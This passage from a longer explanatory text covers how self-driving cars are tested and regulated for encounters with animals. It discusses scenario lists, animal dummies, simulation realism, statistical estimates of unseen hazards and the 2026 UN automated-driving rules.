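The amendment is stricter about collisions than the rules for the road. A self-parking car, limited to 30 km/h, must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. The wording covers a cat crossing a car park, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest object the car must detect, and that object represents a person.

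### The American and French lists

Other governments have drawn up their own lists of scenarios. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from the French transport ministry, reviews several. It describes NHTSA's 2018 list for the US as about 50 functional scenarios based on an analysis of typical American crashes. The list does not set test procedures or parameters for judging the results, so it is less specific than the EU regulation.

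Crash data are a reasonable starting point, but they can undercount collisions with animals. One set of figures that the American team used to set priorities covers only crashes between two light vehicles. Animals triggered about 6,000 of those 3.9 million crashes, which ranks them near the bottom. The figures leave out most animal collisions because most drivers who hit a deer do not also hit another vehicle.

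The American team also drew on an earlier Californian list of driving skills. The list has a single entry for responding to bicycles, pedestrians, animals and other moving objects, so a car could demonstrate this skill with a bicycle without ever encountering an animal.

In 2022, France's DGITM began by systematically combining road layouts, surfaces, slopes, visibility and the positions of other vehicles to generate scenarios. Keeping to a lane produced 896 combinations, and turning left at an intersection produced 5,760. The totals for ordinary manoeuvres add up to more than 20,000 before hazards are added. DGITM then listed hazards for a car driving along a lane, including stopped or swerving vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and inanimate objects. The list did not include animals, and the large number of combinations did not make up for that omission.

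French officials and experts included animals when they wrote shorter lists by hand. Two of the 120 scenarios in a selection from January 2024 mention animals. In one, an animal crosses the road, and in the other, the car reverses with a pedestrian, animal or object behind it. At a seminar that September, participants added one scenario in which an animal suddenly appears in front of the car and one in which the car drives through an area with a lot of wildlife. They put another scenario, in which an animal crosses the road, in the group for vulnerable road users, along with scenarios involving children and cyclists. None of their scenarios based on accident data includes an animal.

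The drive through a wildlife area differs from the other tests because the car should respond before any animal appears, just as a driver who enters a forest at dusk and sees a deer warning sign should slow down and look around. The test is also cheap, since it needs only a suitable road, a sign and a record of the car's speed, with no dummy. Because the speed chosen beforehand often determines whether the car hits a deer, this test might be more useful than another emergency stop.

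DGITM also sorted the scenarios in the EU regulation into a table of 60 rows. Most rows involve a vehicle, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a fixed object as the other party, and some involve no other party. No row covers moving animals unless one counts them as vulnerable road users, as the seminar participants later did.

### Why a finite list cannot prove safety

The French authors warn that responding safely to every scenario on an official list is not enough to demonstrate safety. If it were, the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right scenarios, while EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for considering everything reasonably foreseeable. The authors add that their own lists have no regulatory value.

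One proposal is to use a list of scenarios to check the manufacturer's thoroughness. Suppose the list contains "an animal crosses the road", and a manufacturer whose cars drive through forests has never considered it. The authority then has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer has overlooked other foreseeable situations. This is a sensible use of a short list, but it catches only large omissions, so a manufacturer that tested deer thoroughly but forgot about kangaroos would pass.

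Under the French proposal, the regulator would list broad families of scenarios, and the manufacturer would identify the most severe cases in each family and justify the choice. A car that responds safely to those cases should also respond safely to milder ones. Testers would then pick specific scenarios at random within these limits, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to the exact test.

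Testing only the most severe value works well for some parameters. A car that stops for a deer from 100 km/h in the dark should also stop from 60 km/h in daylight. Other parameters have no single most severe value. In the earlier example, the deer at 2 metres per second was a harder test than the one at 4, and the hardest speed changes with the distance and the speed of the car. Size is another example, because a moose is the most dangerous animal to hit but one of the easiest to detect, while a cat is hard to detect but rarely hurts anyone in the car. The manufacturer would have to test several sizes and speeds in between, but the approach was attractive because it avoided those extra tests.

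According to the French paper, generating scenarios automatically also cannot confirm that the manufacturer has considered every foreseeable situation, that the software has a response to each one, or that the response is safe. Track tests and simulations can help show whether a response is safe. But to foresee the situations in the first place, someone has to know which animals a vehicle might meet and how they move, for example that kangaroos hop.

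### Animal dummies and consumer tests

Driving a car at a live deer to see whether the car stops would be unethical, so track tests need a dummy. The EU regulation allows dummies in place of road users if they have the characteristics that matter to the car's sensors. This requirement is demanding for a deer dummy. It needs the right outline and coat for cameras, a fur-like reflection of laser light for lidar, an echo of the right strength for radar, and a warm body for thermal cameras.

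A poorly made dummy can make a test too easy or too hard. A metal frame under the fur could return a much stronger radar echo than a real deer and so be easier to detect. An unheated dummy at night would have almost no contrast in a thermal image, so a car that relied on a thermal camera could fail the test but stop for a real deer. Testers can find such errors by recording a real animal, for example on a deer farm, with the same sensors at the same distance and comparing the results with the dummy's.

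Movement is harder to imitate. A platform that can pull a dummy cyclist across the lane at 15 km/h is fast enough to imitate a deer crossing at 14.4 km/h (4 metres per second), but the dummy glides at a constant speed with stiff legs. Its radar echo lacks the spread of frequencies that a walking animal's moving legs produce, and it does not hesitate or turn back. A gliding kangaroo dummy would not have exposed the problem Volvo's engineers found in Australia, because their software misjudged a kangaroo's distance only while the animal was in the air.

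Some animal dummies are made for crash tests instead. The Swedish engineer Magnus Gens built a moose dummy from rubber discs so that carmakers could study what hitting a moose does to a windscreen and roof. Such a dummy needs the right mass and stiffness, but it does not have to look like a moose to a camera. In the well-known "moose test", a driver swerves around traffic cones, not a moose, to check whether the car stays stable.

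Consumer ratings give carmakers little reason to invest in animal detection. Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to cars sold in Europe, and its Australasian counterpart ANCAP test emergency braking with dummy cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. As of late 2026, neither appears to score braking for animals. The EU regulation suggests Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for testing with crossing pedestrians and cyclists, so if Euro NCAP added an animal test, approval testing could also come to include it.

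Euro NCAP would have to adapt such a test for driverless cars. Tests of driver assistance usually prescribe the car's speed when the dummy starts to move. A cautious ADS may notice a deer dummy standing on the verge and slow from 80 to 60 km/h before it moves. Strictly, this invalidates the test because the car is no longer at the prescribed speed. But a careful driver would also slow down, so a fair test would count this as a success. The tester could instead start the dummy when the car reaches a fixed point on the road, whatever its speed, and judge the outcome.

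### Waymo's simulated elephant

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes for testing its software. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The announcement shows encounters with an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus.

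Most driving simulators learn only from recordings made on the road, so they have little information about animals the fleet has never encountered. Genie 3 presumably learned what an elephant looks like from ordinary videos. Waymo's engineers can request a scene in plain language, change the weather or time of day, and move other road users around. They can also change the path a car took in a recording, for example to test what would have happened if a car that braked for a dog had driven on.

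The model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results because the scene actually happened. Drivers have uploaded many videos of kangaroos, moose and cattle, so they could be a good source of animal encounters from regions where Waymo has never driven. But the animal in the video was reacting to the car that filmed it. If the simulated car brakes earlier, a real animal might have behaved differently, and the footage does not show how.

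The announcement describes the scenes as "hyper-realistic" but gives no figures to support this. It does not report whether Waymo's software detects generated animals as often as real ones, or how closely the generated lidar data match real measurements. It also does not mention radar, although Waymo's newest cars carry six radar sensors. Even if the pictures look convincing to people, the data may not resemble what the sensors would record.

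An elephant is also fairly easy to detect. At 50 metres, the lidar described earlier would get about 200 points from the side of an elephant and about two from a cat. The elephant is more useful for testing what the car does after detecting it, such as whether it waits, backs up or tries to squeeze past. The animals that robotaxis have hit were mostly small, and several were partly hidden or already under the car. The announcement shows no such encounters, although the model may be able to generate them.

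Even an unrealistic animal can help engineers find faults. If the car drives into a generated longhorn, they can look for the cause and check whether the same fault would occur with a real one. A successful run is much weaker evidence, since the software may have avoided the longhorn only because it was easier to detect than a real one.

### What would show that a simulated animal is realistic?

Engineers can check whether a network detects a generated animal as reliably as a real one by running it on pictures of both, at the same distances and in the same light. If the simulation is good, the detection rates should be close. The Deakin University kangaroo study described earlier includes such a comparison for two networks.

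Its simulation overestimated the larger network's performance by 6 points and the smaller one's by 35. Both networks were trained on simulated images, so the gaps may be larger than they would be for networks trained on real ones. The real images may also have been harder. Still, a simulator may predict real performance well for one version of the software but not the next, so developers should repeat the comparison after major changes.

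Such comparisons need many recordings of real animals. If a network detects 90 out of 100 real deer, its true detection rate could be from 83 to 94 per cent. To know the rate to within 2 points, the developer needs nearly 900 deer for just one species in one kind of light. A developer with 900 recordings of deer at night has less need for simulated ones. Simulation would be most useful for elephants, but there are hardly any recordings of them to check it against.

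Engineers could first check the simulator on common animals. Waymo's cars meet dogs every day, so its engineers could generate thousands of dogs and measure how much they differ from recorded ones, with separate results for small, distant and half-hidden animals. If the differences are small in every group, the generated elephants become more credible, though a model that renders dogs well could still get elephants wrong. Engineers could also record more animals by parking a car with a full set of sensors at a zoo or a cattle ranch for a few days.

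Checking how an animal reflects laser light is a separate task, because video does not directly record it. Lidar uses infrared light, and a coat that looks dark to a camera may reflect infrared well. Engineers can count the points that the generated animal returns at each distance and compare the strength of those points with real measurements. The lidar described earlier gets about ten points from the side of a deer at 50 metres. If the simulation produced 30, the software would detect the deer too early, and all the stopping distances would look better than they are.

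Simulating animals' movement requires data on how real animals behave near vehicles. A developer could, for example, simulate the 63 approaches in the Ohio study described in the previous section, in which researchers drove a pickup truck at wild deer. If the simulated deer crossed in front of the truck only five times, instead of 23, the road would look much safer than it was at that site. If they all fled at around 69 metres, the median flight distance would be right, but the simulation would lack the unpredictable deer that cause most of the danger. Both errors are a reasonable worry in a model that learned from videos, because people rarely film a deer standing still in the dark.

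This comparison only makes sense if the simulated animal can react to the car. In open-loop testing, the software faces a recorded situation that does not change in response to its actions, while in closed-loop testing the rest of the scene responds. An open-loop test is enough to show whether the car detects a deer. Testing whether braking or sounding the horn makes the deer run the wrong way requires a closed loop, and the result then depends on how well the deer's behaviour is modelled.

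The EU regulation requires manufacturers that use simulation as evidence to document the simulation's assumptions, limitations and sources of error, and to compare its results with physical tests. Suitable measures for the comparison include detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment when the car starts to brake. Manufacturers must also try to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. The direction in which a simulated deer bolts is largely a matter of chance, and developers can account for it by running the scenario many times. More runs would not correct a wrong value for how the deer's wet coat reflects a laser, because that error comes from missing knowledge.

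The framework sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer chooses one and justifies it to the approval authority. The regulation forbids manufacturers from replacing the compulsory physical tests with simulation, but none of those tests requires an animal. Unless the authority asks for more, all of a manufacturer's evidence on animals could therefore come from simulation.

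## How can developers estimate what their cars have not yet met?

A list of test scenarios contains only what somebody thought to include. Developers can't identify the missing animals from a record of real encounters either, but they can use it to estimate how much is missing. The method comes partly from the work of Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wanted to know, in the early 1940s, how many new species he would find in another two years. He had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). Because he had caught so many species only once, there were probably others he had not caught at all.

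### How likely is the next animal to be of a new kind?

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a fleet's log records the kind of animal in each of *n* encounters. If one encounter is drawn at random, its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appears exactly once in the log. If *f*₁ kinds appear once, the chance of drawing one of them is *f*₁/*n*.

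If the encounters are independent and conditions stay the same, their order does not matter, so the latest encounter is no different from a random draw. The chance that it brought a new kind was therefore also about *f*₁/*n*. The next encounter is in almost the same position, so

P(new kind) ≈ *f*₁/*n*

This is the Good-Turing estimate. On average it is slightly too high, because the log is one encounter longer by then.

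The table shows an invented log for one month.

| Times a kind appears | Number of kinds | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 8 | 16 |
| Three times | 5 | 15 |
| Four times | 3 | 12 |
| Five times or more | 12 | 1,945 |
| Total | 40 | 2,000 |

The chance that the next animal is of a new kind is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent. Because this estimate rests on so few rare kinds, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

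### How many kinds are left?

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the number of missing kinds, *f*₀, also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds that appear twice:

*f*₀ ≈ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For the invented log this gives 12²/(2 × 8), or 9, so the fleet has met 40 of about 49 kinds. The formula is exact on average if all kinds are equally common. If each kind appears λ times on average, the numbers of kinds that appear never, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, and λ cancels out of the formula. Real animals differ greatly in how common they are, so the true number of missing kinds is higher, and nine is a minimum. For Corbet's butterflies, the minimum is 94 more species.

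In 1956 Good and George Toulmin published a formula for forecasting how many new kinds will appear in a second period as long as the first. It adds the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. For Corbet, it predicted 75 new species in two more years. For the invented log, it predicts 12 − 8 + 5 − 3, or 6 new kinds next month, if the terms for the more common kinds roughly cancel. The developer can therefore expect about 12 encounters next month (0.6 per cent of 2,000) with perhaps six kinds of animal not yet in the log.

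### From butterflies to software

Software testers already use these estimates. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the software under test. Each input corresponds to a trapped animal and each behaviour of the software to a species. If the fuzzer has found no security flaw, the chance that the next input produces any new behaviour is an estimated upper limit on the chance that it exposes a flaw. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using 8.2 months of computing time in total. They were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer based new inputs partly on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent draws.

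A fuzzer's inputs may look nothing like what people do with the software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the Good-Turing estimate to problems that users run into during a trial release. It notes that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Similarly, a developer should worry less about how many kinds of animal its cars have not yet met than about the chance of meeting one of them.

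The method needs a record of every encounter, including repeats. A list with one entry per defect is unsuitable because every defect on it appears exactly once. A log that keeps one example of each animal and deletes the duplicates has the same problem. Simulated animals do not belong in the log either, because engineers decide how often each animal appears in a simulation.

The estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the mean estimate after 25 encounters was 29.3 per cent and the mean true value was 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of the samples. A developer who needs a cautious figure for the invented log should use about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

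### The rule of three

A car with good generic obstacle detection may brake safely for a kind of animal it has never met, such as a wombat, so not every new animal leads to a failure. To put an upper limit on the failure rate, developers can use the rule of three: if a car gets through *n* independent encounters without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule comes from the probability that a car gets through *n* encounters without failing. If the car fails in a share *p* of encounters, that probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so a car with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Fifty successful stops for a dummy deer, for example, are still consistent with a failure rate of 6 per cent, even for that dummy in those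 conditions. If the car fails once in *n* encounters, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

The next table applies the rule to four kinds of animal in the invented log, assuming that the cars handled every encounter correctly. It uses the exact formula for the smallest numbers.

| Kind | Encounters in a month | Failure rate still possible | Time to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 900 | 0.3% | 10 days |
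| Raccoon | 100 | 3% | 3 months |
| Coyote | 10 | 26% | 2½ years |
| A kind seen once | 1 | 95% | 25 years |

A fleet ten times as large would still need two and a half years for a single rare kind of animal. Combining all 2,000 encounters lowers the limit on the failure rate to 0.15 per cent, but nearly half of those encounters are with dogs. The cars could fail every time they meet a kind of animal that makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters and still stay within that limit.

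*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a system's overall accuracy into a part for situations with enough data and a part for the rest. Developers can split failures the same way. If known kinds of animal make up 99.4 per cent of encounters and the cars fail in 0.15 per cent of those, they add about 0.15 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The unseen kinds add between 0 and 0.6 points, depending on how well the cars handle animals they have never met. In the worst case, the unseen kinds cause about four times as many failures as the known kinds.

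### Why not simply count miles?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the American research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this type. It estimates how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Based on the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

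Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the 275 million, but its cars drove most of them after the service opened to the public. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists further problems with the calculation, including that each software update may invalidate the earlier miles and that companies can choose a human death rate that makes their cars look safer.

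Deaths in crashes involving animals are too rare for mileage to be a practical test of safety. In the US, these crashes kill about 277 people per 3.2 trillion miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 35 billion miles without such a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Counting encounters with animals is quicker because most miles contain no animal, and a near miss or a late reaction is informative even when nobody is hurt.

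### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that testing a car on the road and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough. Whether he is right depends on how the risk is spread across common and rare hazards.

Suppose surprises cause a failure in one encounter in 1,000, and engineers fix each type of surprise perfectly after the fleet meets it once. If there are ten types, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per encounter, the fleet will have met about 95 per cent of them after 30,000 encounters, and the failure rate will have dropped to about 1 in 20,000. If there are instead 100,000 types, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million, the failure rate at the start is the same. But after 30,000 encounters the engineers will have fixed only about 30 types, and the failure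 rate will have dropped by about 0.03 per cent of its starting value.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish these two cases. With ten types, only one or two will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 0.005 per cent. With 100,000 types, nearly all 30 surprises will be different, so the estimate is about 30/30,000, or 0.1 per cent, and the developer knows that the fixes have barely helped. Chao's estimate does badly in the second case. Probably no type will have appeared twice, so the formula divides by zero, and a common correction gives 435 missing types when the true number is 99,970.

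Ordinary software has this problem too. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing one of them hardly changes the risk.

For animals, the tail of species is probably shorter than Koopman's argument requires, because a limited number of species live near roads. The tail of combinations is much longer. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something looked odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. A car that drove between them would have dragged the dog along, and perhaps its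 owner. Any decent training set includes both dogs and pedestrians. However, Koopman gives no measured distribution of such surprises, so his argument is a good reason to measure the tail but does not establish how heavy it is.

Zhao and colleagues show that staged tests can find rare faults faster than ordinary driving, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a fault appears in one in 500 ordinary encounters, but in one in ten staged encounters with a small animal at night. The chance of missing the fault is 4 per cent after 30 such tests, compared with 94 per cent after 30 ordinary encounters. But if engineers spread 3,000 tests over 1,000 scenarios and only three tests involve a small animal at night, the chance of missing it is 73 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent after 3,000 ordinary encounters. Staged tests therefore work best when engineers already suspect where the fault is.

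Koopman expects companies to keep relying on remote assistants to handle surprises. But an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, which is far too long when a deer runs into the road.

### Who decides what counts as a kind?

All these estimates depend on how developers categorise encounters. If the software labels every animal "animal", the log contains only one kind. No kind then appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of meeting something new is zero. Recording species, posture, light and distance makes nearly every encounter unique, and the estimate approaches 100 per cent.

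Pal and colleagues measured this effect with motion sensors worn on the body. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then split them by the sensor's tilt into 44 states, and by intensity of movement into 78. Each split raised the share of use that fell into states with too few examples. With even finer states, about 95 per cent of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They present the agreement as evidence that the method is general, but it may mainly show that anyone can reach 95 per cent by making the categories fine enough.

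Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found a similar effect on German motorways. They asked how many recorded scenarios a developer needs to be 95 per cent sure of having seen every kind, including an unknown one that makes up one scenario in 1,000. In an earlier study with 15 artificial kinds, the answer was 2,991, almost exactly the 3,000 that the rule of three gives. With 64 kinds from real traffic it was 3,853, and with 253 kinds it was 35,773. The training set had 9,841 scenarios, which was enough for the 64 kinds but far too few for the 253. The longer list probably includes kinds that appeared only once in the training set, and a developer needs about 30,000 scenarios to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a kind that rare.

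A sensible compromise is to put animals in separate categories only where the car might treat them differently. Dog breeds matter little, but a dog lying down may need its own category. Developers should choose the categories before looking at the results, and also give estimates for a coarser and a finer list.

Measures of scenario coverage have the same weakness. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) found that 3,702 possible scenario classes never occurred in 1,104 hours of simulated driving, but such a count includes only classes the engineers had defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes between whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover the recordings. For example, a database could describe every animal in a company's Californian recordings but contain no kangaroos.

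### Herds, new regions and software updates

Animal encounters are rarely independent. If a car passes five escaped goats in one evening, the log records five encounters, so goats no longer count as a kind seen only once, and the estimate is too low. Engineers can correct for this by counting each kind at most once per night and neighbourhood. Suppose this reduces the invented log from 2,000 entries to 1,200 and leaves six more kinds with a single entry. The estimate then rises from 0.6 per cent to 18/1,200, or 1.5 per cent.

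A night is an arbitrary period, so engineers should also try others. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes this check for 12 estimates of the total number of kinds in software testing. An estimate that changes a lot when the period goes from 15 minutes to an hour is probably unreliable.

A log also applies only to the season and region it comes from. No formula can use an October log to estimate which animals will appear in May. Suppose the fleet in the example expands to Canberra, and the first 50 encounters there include ten new kinds, each seen once. The local estimate is 10/50, or 20 per cent. If the company adds these encounters to its old log, the estimate becomes 22/2,050, or 1.1 per cent, which hides the problem in Canberra. Keeping separate logs avoids this, but each log is smaller, so its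 estimate is less certain.

A software update does not change the animals near the road, so the estimate of new kinds remains useful if the log is accurate. The rule of three, however, relies on a clean record that is evidence only about the old software. Developers can recover some of this evidence for the new version by running it on the old sensor recordings, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Like any open-loop test, this checks only whether the new software detects each animal.

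The most direct check is to forecast how many new kinds of animal the cars will meet, then compare the forecast with what they do meet. If a developer predicts six new kinds for next month and the cars meet 25, something is wrong with the assumptions behind the forecast. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes this type of check among the developer's tasks after release, as a way to monitor whether the earlier risk estimate was accurate.

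### Animals that never enter the log

An animal that the software fails to detect does not appear in the log, and neither does a collision with it if the car registers no bump. The estimates therefore apply only to animals that the car notices, and more driving does not correct this. This is worse than ordinary missing data because the missing animals are the ones the car handles worst. A car that never detects hedgehogs could run over every one it meets and log no collisions.

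To estimate how many animals the car's software missed, developers need a second way of finding them, such as having people or a slower, more powerful program search the raw recordings. They can then use another method from ecology, in which researchers mark some animals, release them and count how many of the marked animals appear in a second catch. Suppose the software finds 900 animals, the second search finds 800, and 720 are in both. The software found 720 of the second search's 800, or 90 per cent. If that rate holds for all the animals, the total is 900/0.9, or 1,000. The software therefore missed about 100, including about 20 that the second search also missed.

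This works only if the two searches miss different animals. If both use the same dark video, neither will find a grey kitten on grey tarmac, and the estimated total will be too low. A thermal camera on some of the cars would make the second search more independent, at least for warm-blooded animals. Roadkill surveys along the fleet's routes do not depend on the cars' sensors. They cannot show which vehicle killed an animal, but if surveyors keep finding hedgehogs on streets where the log contains none, the cars are probably failing to detect them.

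## What do regulators and standards require for hazards that are not on a list?

A developer can estimate how many kinds of animal its cars have yet to meet, but the authority that approves the cars has to decide whether they may drive before they have met them. Vehicle authorities have traditionally relied on fixed pass-or-fail tests, and nobody can write one for an animal they have not thought of. A brake test, for example, specifies a speed, a road surface and a maximum stopping distance.

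### From fixed tests to audits

UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. It contains exact figures; for example, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle forum that the drafts of the newest UN rules rely less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. They rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system, and in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting what happens once the cars are in use.

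A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. If a test driver in Australia reports that the car misjudged a kangaroo, an auditor can check whether the report reached the perception engineers, who decided what to do about it, and whether anyone had the power to stop the next software release. These checks don't require a list of animals. But an auditor could find every procedure in order at a company that has never considered kangaroos, so someone who knows something about the local animals also has to examine the contents of the safety case.

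### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has much the same content but also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

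Neither text binds manufacturers yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. The GTR has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

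The law firm Sidley Austin summarises the draft GTR in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and describe the ODD, including its roads, weather, light and traffic. It must test the ADS on tracks, on public roads and in simulation, and show that the simulation is credible. It must then demonstrate in a safety case that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. After release, it must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them.

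The GTR's requirements for driving itself are general, with no numerical limits or prescribed technology. They state that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the ADS must aim to make an unavoidable collision less severe. A manufacturer whose ODD includes woodland roads at night therefore has to make its own argument about deer. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests, so how demanding the process is depends on whether the authority thinks to ask for them.

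Manufacturers have to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, meaning those a diligent manufacturer could have anticipated from available knowledge, even if the manufacturer in question did not. Kangaroos near Canberra are foreseeable, since Australian insurers handle thousands of claims for collisions with them every year. Whether a rarer hazard is foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. An elephant standing in a lane in San Francisco is not foreseeable as an elephant, but it is foreseeable as a large animal of some unexpected kind. Authorities should use the broad description, because otherwise a manufacturer could call almost any rare animal unforeseeable.

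ISO, the international standards organisation, defines "unreasonable risk" as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context, which gives an engineer no threshold. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of human-driven vehicles in similar services and situations. A car could therefore make up for being worse than human drivers at avoiding moose by being better at avoiding pedestrians. However, the regulation's preamble refers to the absence of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios", and an authority could cite that wording to justify judging moose separately.

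The UN standard holds automated vehicles to the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is stricter than an older industry white paper on BMW Group's press site, which uses the average human driver as its benchmark. A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose between approaches, such as using data on human drivers or describing how a careful driver behaves. Describing behaviour works better for cats and ducks, because people seldom report hitting them. For example, a careful driver slows down at a deer warning sign and does not pull away while a bystander is reaching for a cat under the car.

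### Is a dog a road user?

In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how technology affects animals, asked the UN working party preparing the rules to include animals in its definition of "other road user". According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the working party's experts noted that the draft already recognised animals as operationally relevant, because an annex table lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some said the definition was critical and questioned whether an ADS should have to respond to insects, for example. They postponed the proposal to a July meeting in Brussels, about three weeks after the World Forum voted to adopt the rules without it.

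Three proposals on animals at the July meeting would change the guidance that accompanies the rules, but not the definition itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one would interpret "other road user" as any entity that uses public roads. That would cover people who know the traffic rules as well as "other sentient entities" that may behave unpredictably, such as children and animals. The safety case would have to address both groups wherever they matter in the ODD. The other two proposals, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would add animals to lists of examples. One would add animals and children, including those under the vehicle, to the examples of safety-relevant objects, and the other would name animals in the examples of driving situations and test scenarios.

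Mentioning animals under the vehicle would probably make the most practical difference, because safety cases would then have to address situations like KitKat's. Grouping animals with children is also sensible, since a car that allows for a toddler's unpredictability already allows for much of a dog's. The word "sentient" is a weaker choice because scientists disagree about whether insects are sentient, which raises the same objection. A minimum size would be easier to test, although it would leave out frogs and perhaps hedgehogs.

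It is unclear whether the revised guidance will include animals. The Brussels meeting dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes, and GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention risk management and reporting but no decision on animals. The working party sent the revised guidance to the World Forum in November, for adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so its legal effect will be limited even if it includes animals.

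### What the definition changes

The experts had a point about detection, because a dog running into the road is relevant to driving under any definition, and the ADS has to detect it and respond. But the definition affects whose harm counts. If a dog is only an obstacle, hitting it matters only because of the danger to people. A manufacturer could then program its cars not to brake for cats without increasing the risk that the safety case has to justify. If a dog is a road user, its injury is itself a harm, and the manufacturer has to show that the risk to dogs is no greater than with a careful driver.

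A good argument against simply adding animals to the definition is that the rules would then use the same words for a dog and a pedestrian, with no order of priority for when the car can't protect both. Germany's ethics commission gave people priority over animals, and the UN rules would need a similar provision.

The definition could also change the evidence a manufacturer has to collect. A European Commission proposal from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), calls for evidence that captures a broad range of other road users' real behaviour. If "other road users" included animals, a few runs with a deer dummy sliding at constant speed would hardly be enough.

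Reporting has separate criteria. Under the EU regulation, a collision counts as a critical occurrence if someone needs medical attention, if damage to a vehicle or fixed object exceeds a threshold, or if an airbag deploys. KitKat's death would have met none of these criteria. The UN guidance also sets thresholds for critical occurrences. Redefining "road user" would not change criteria that refer to injured persons, so anyone who wants manufacturers to report pet deaths would also have to get the reporting criteria amended.

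### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

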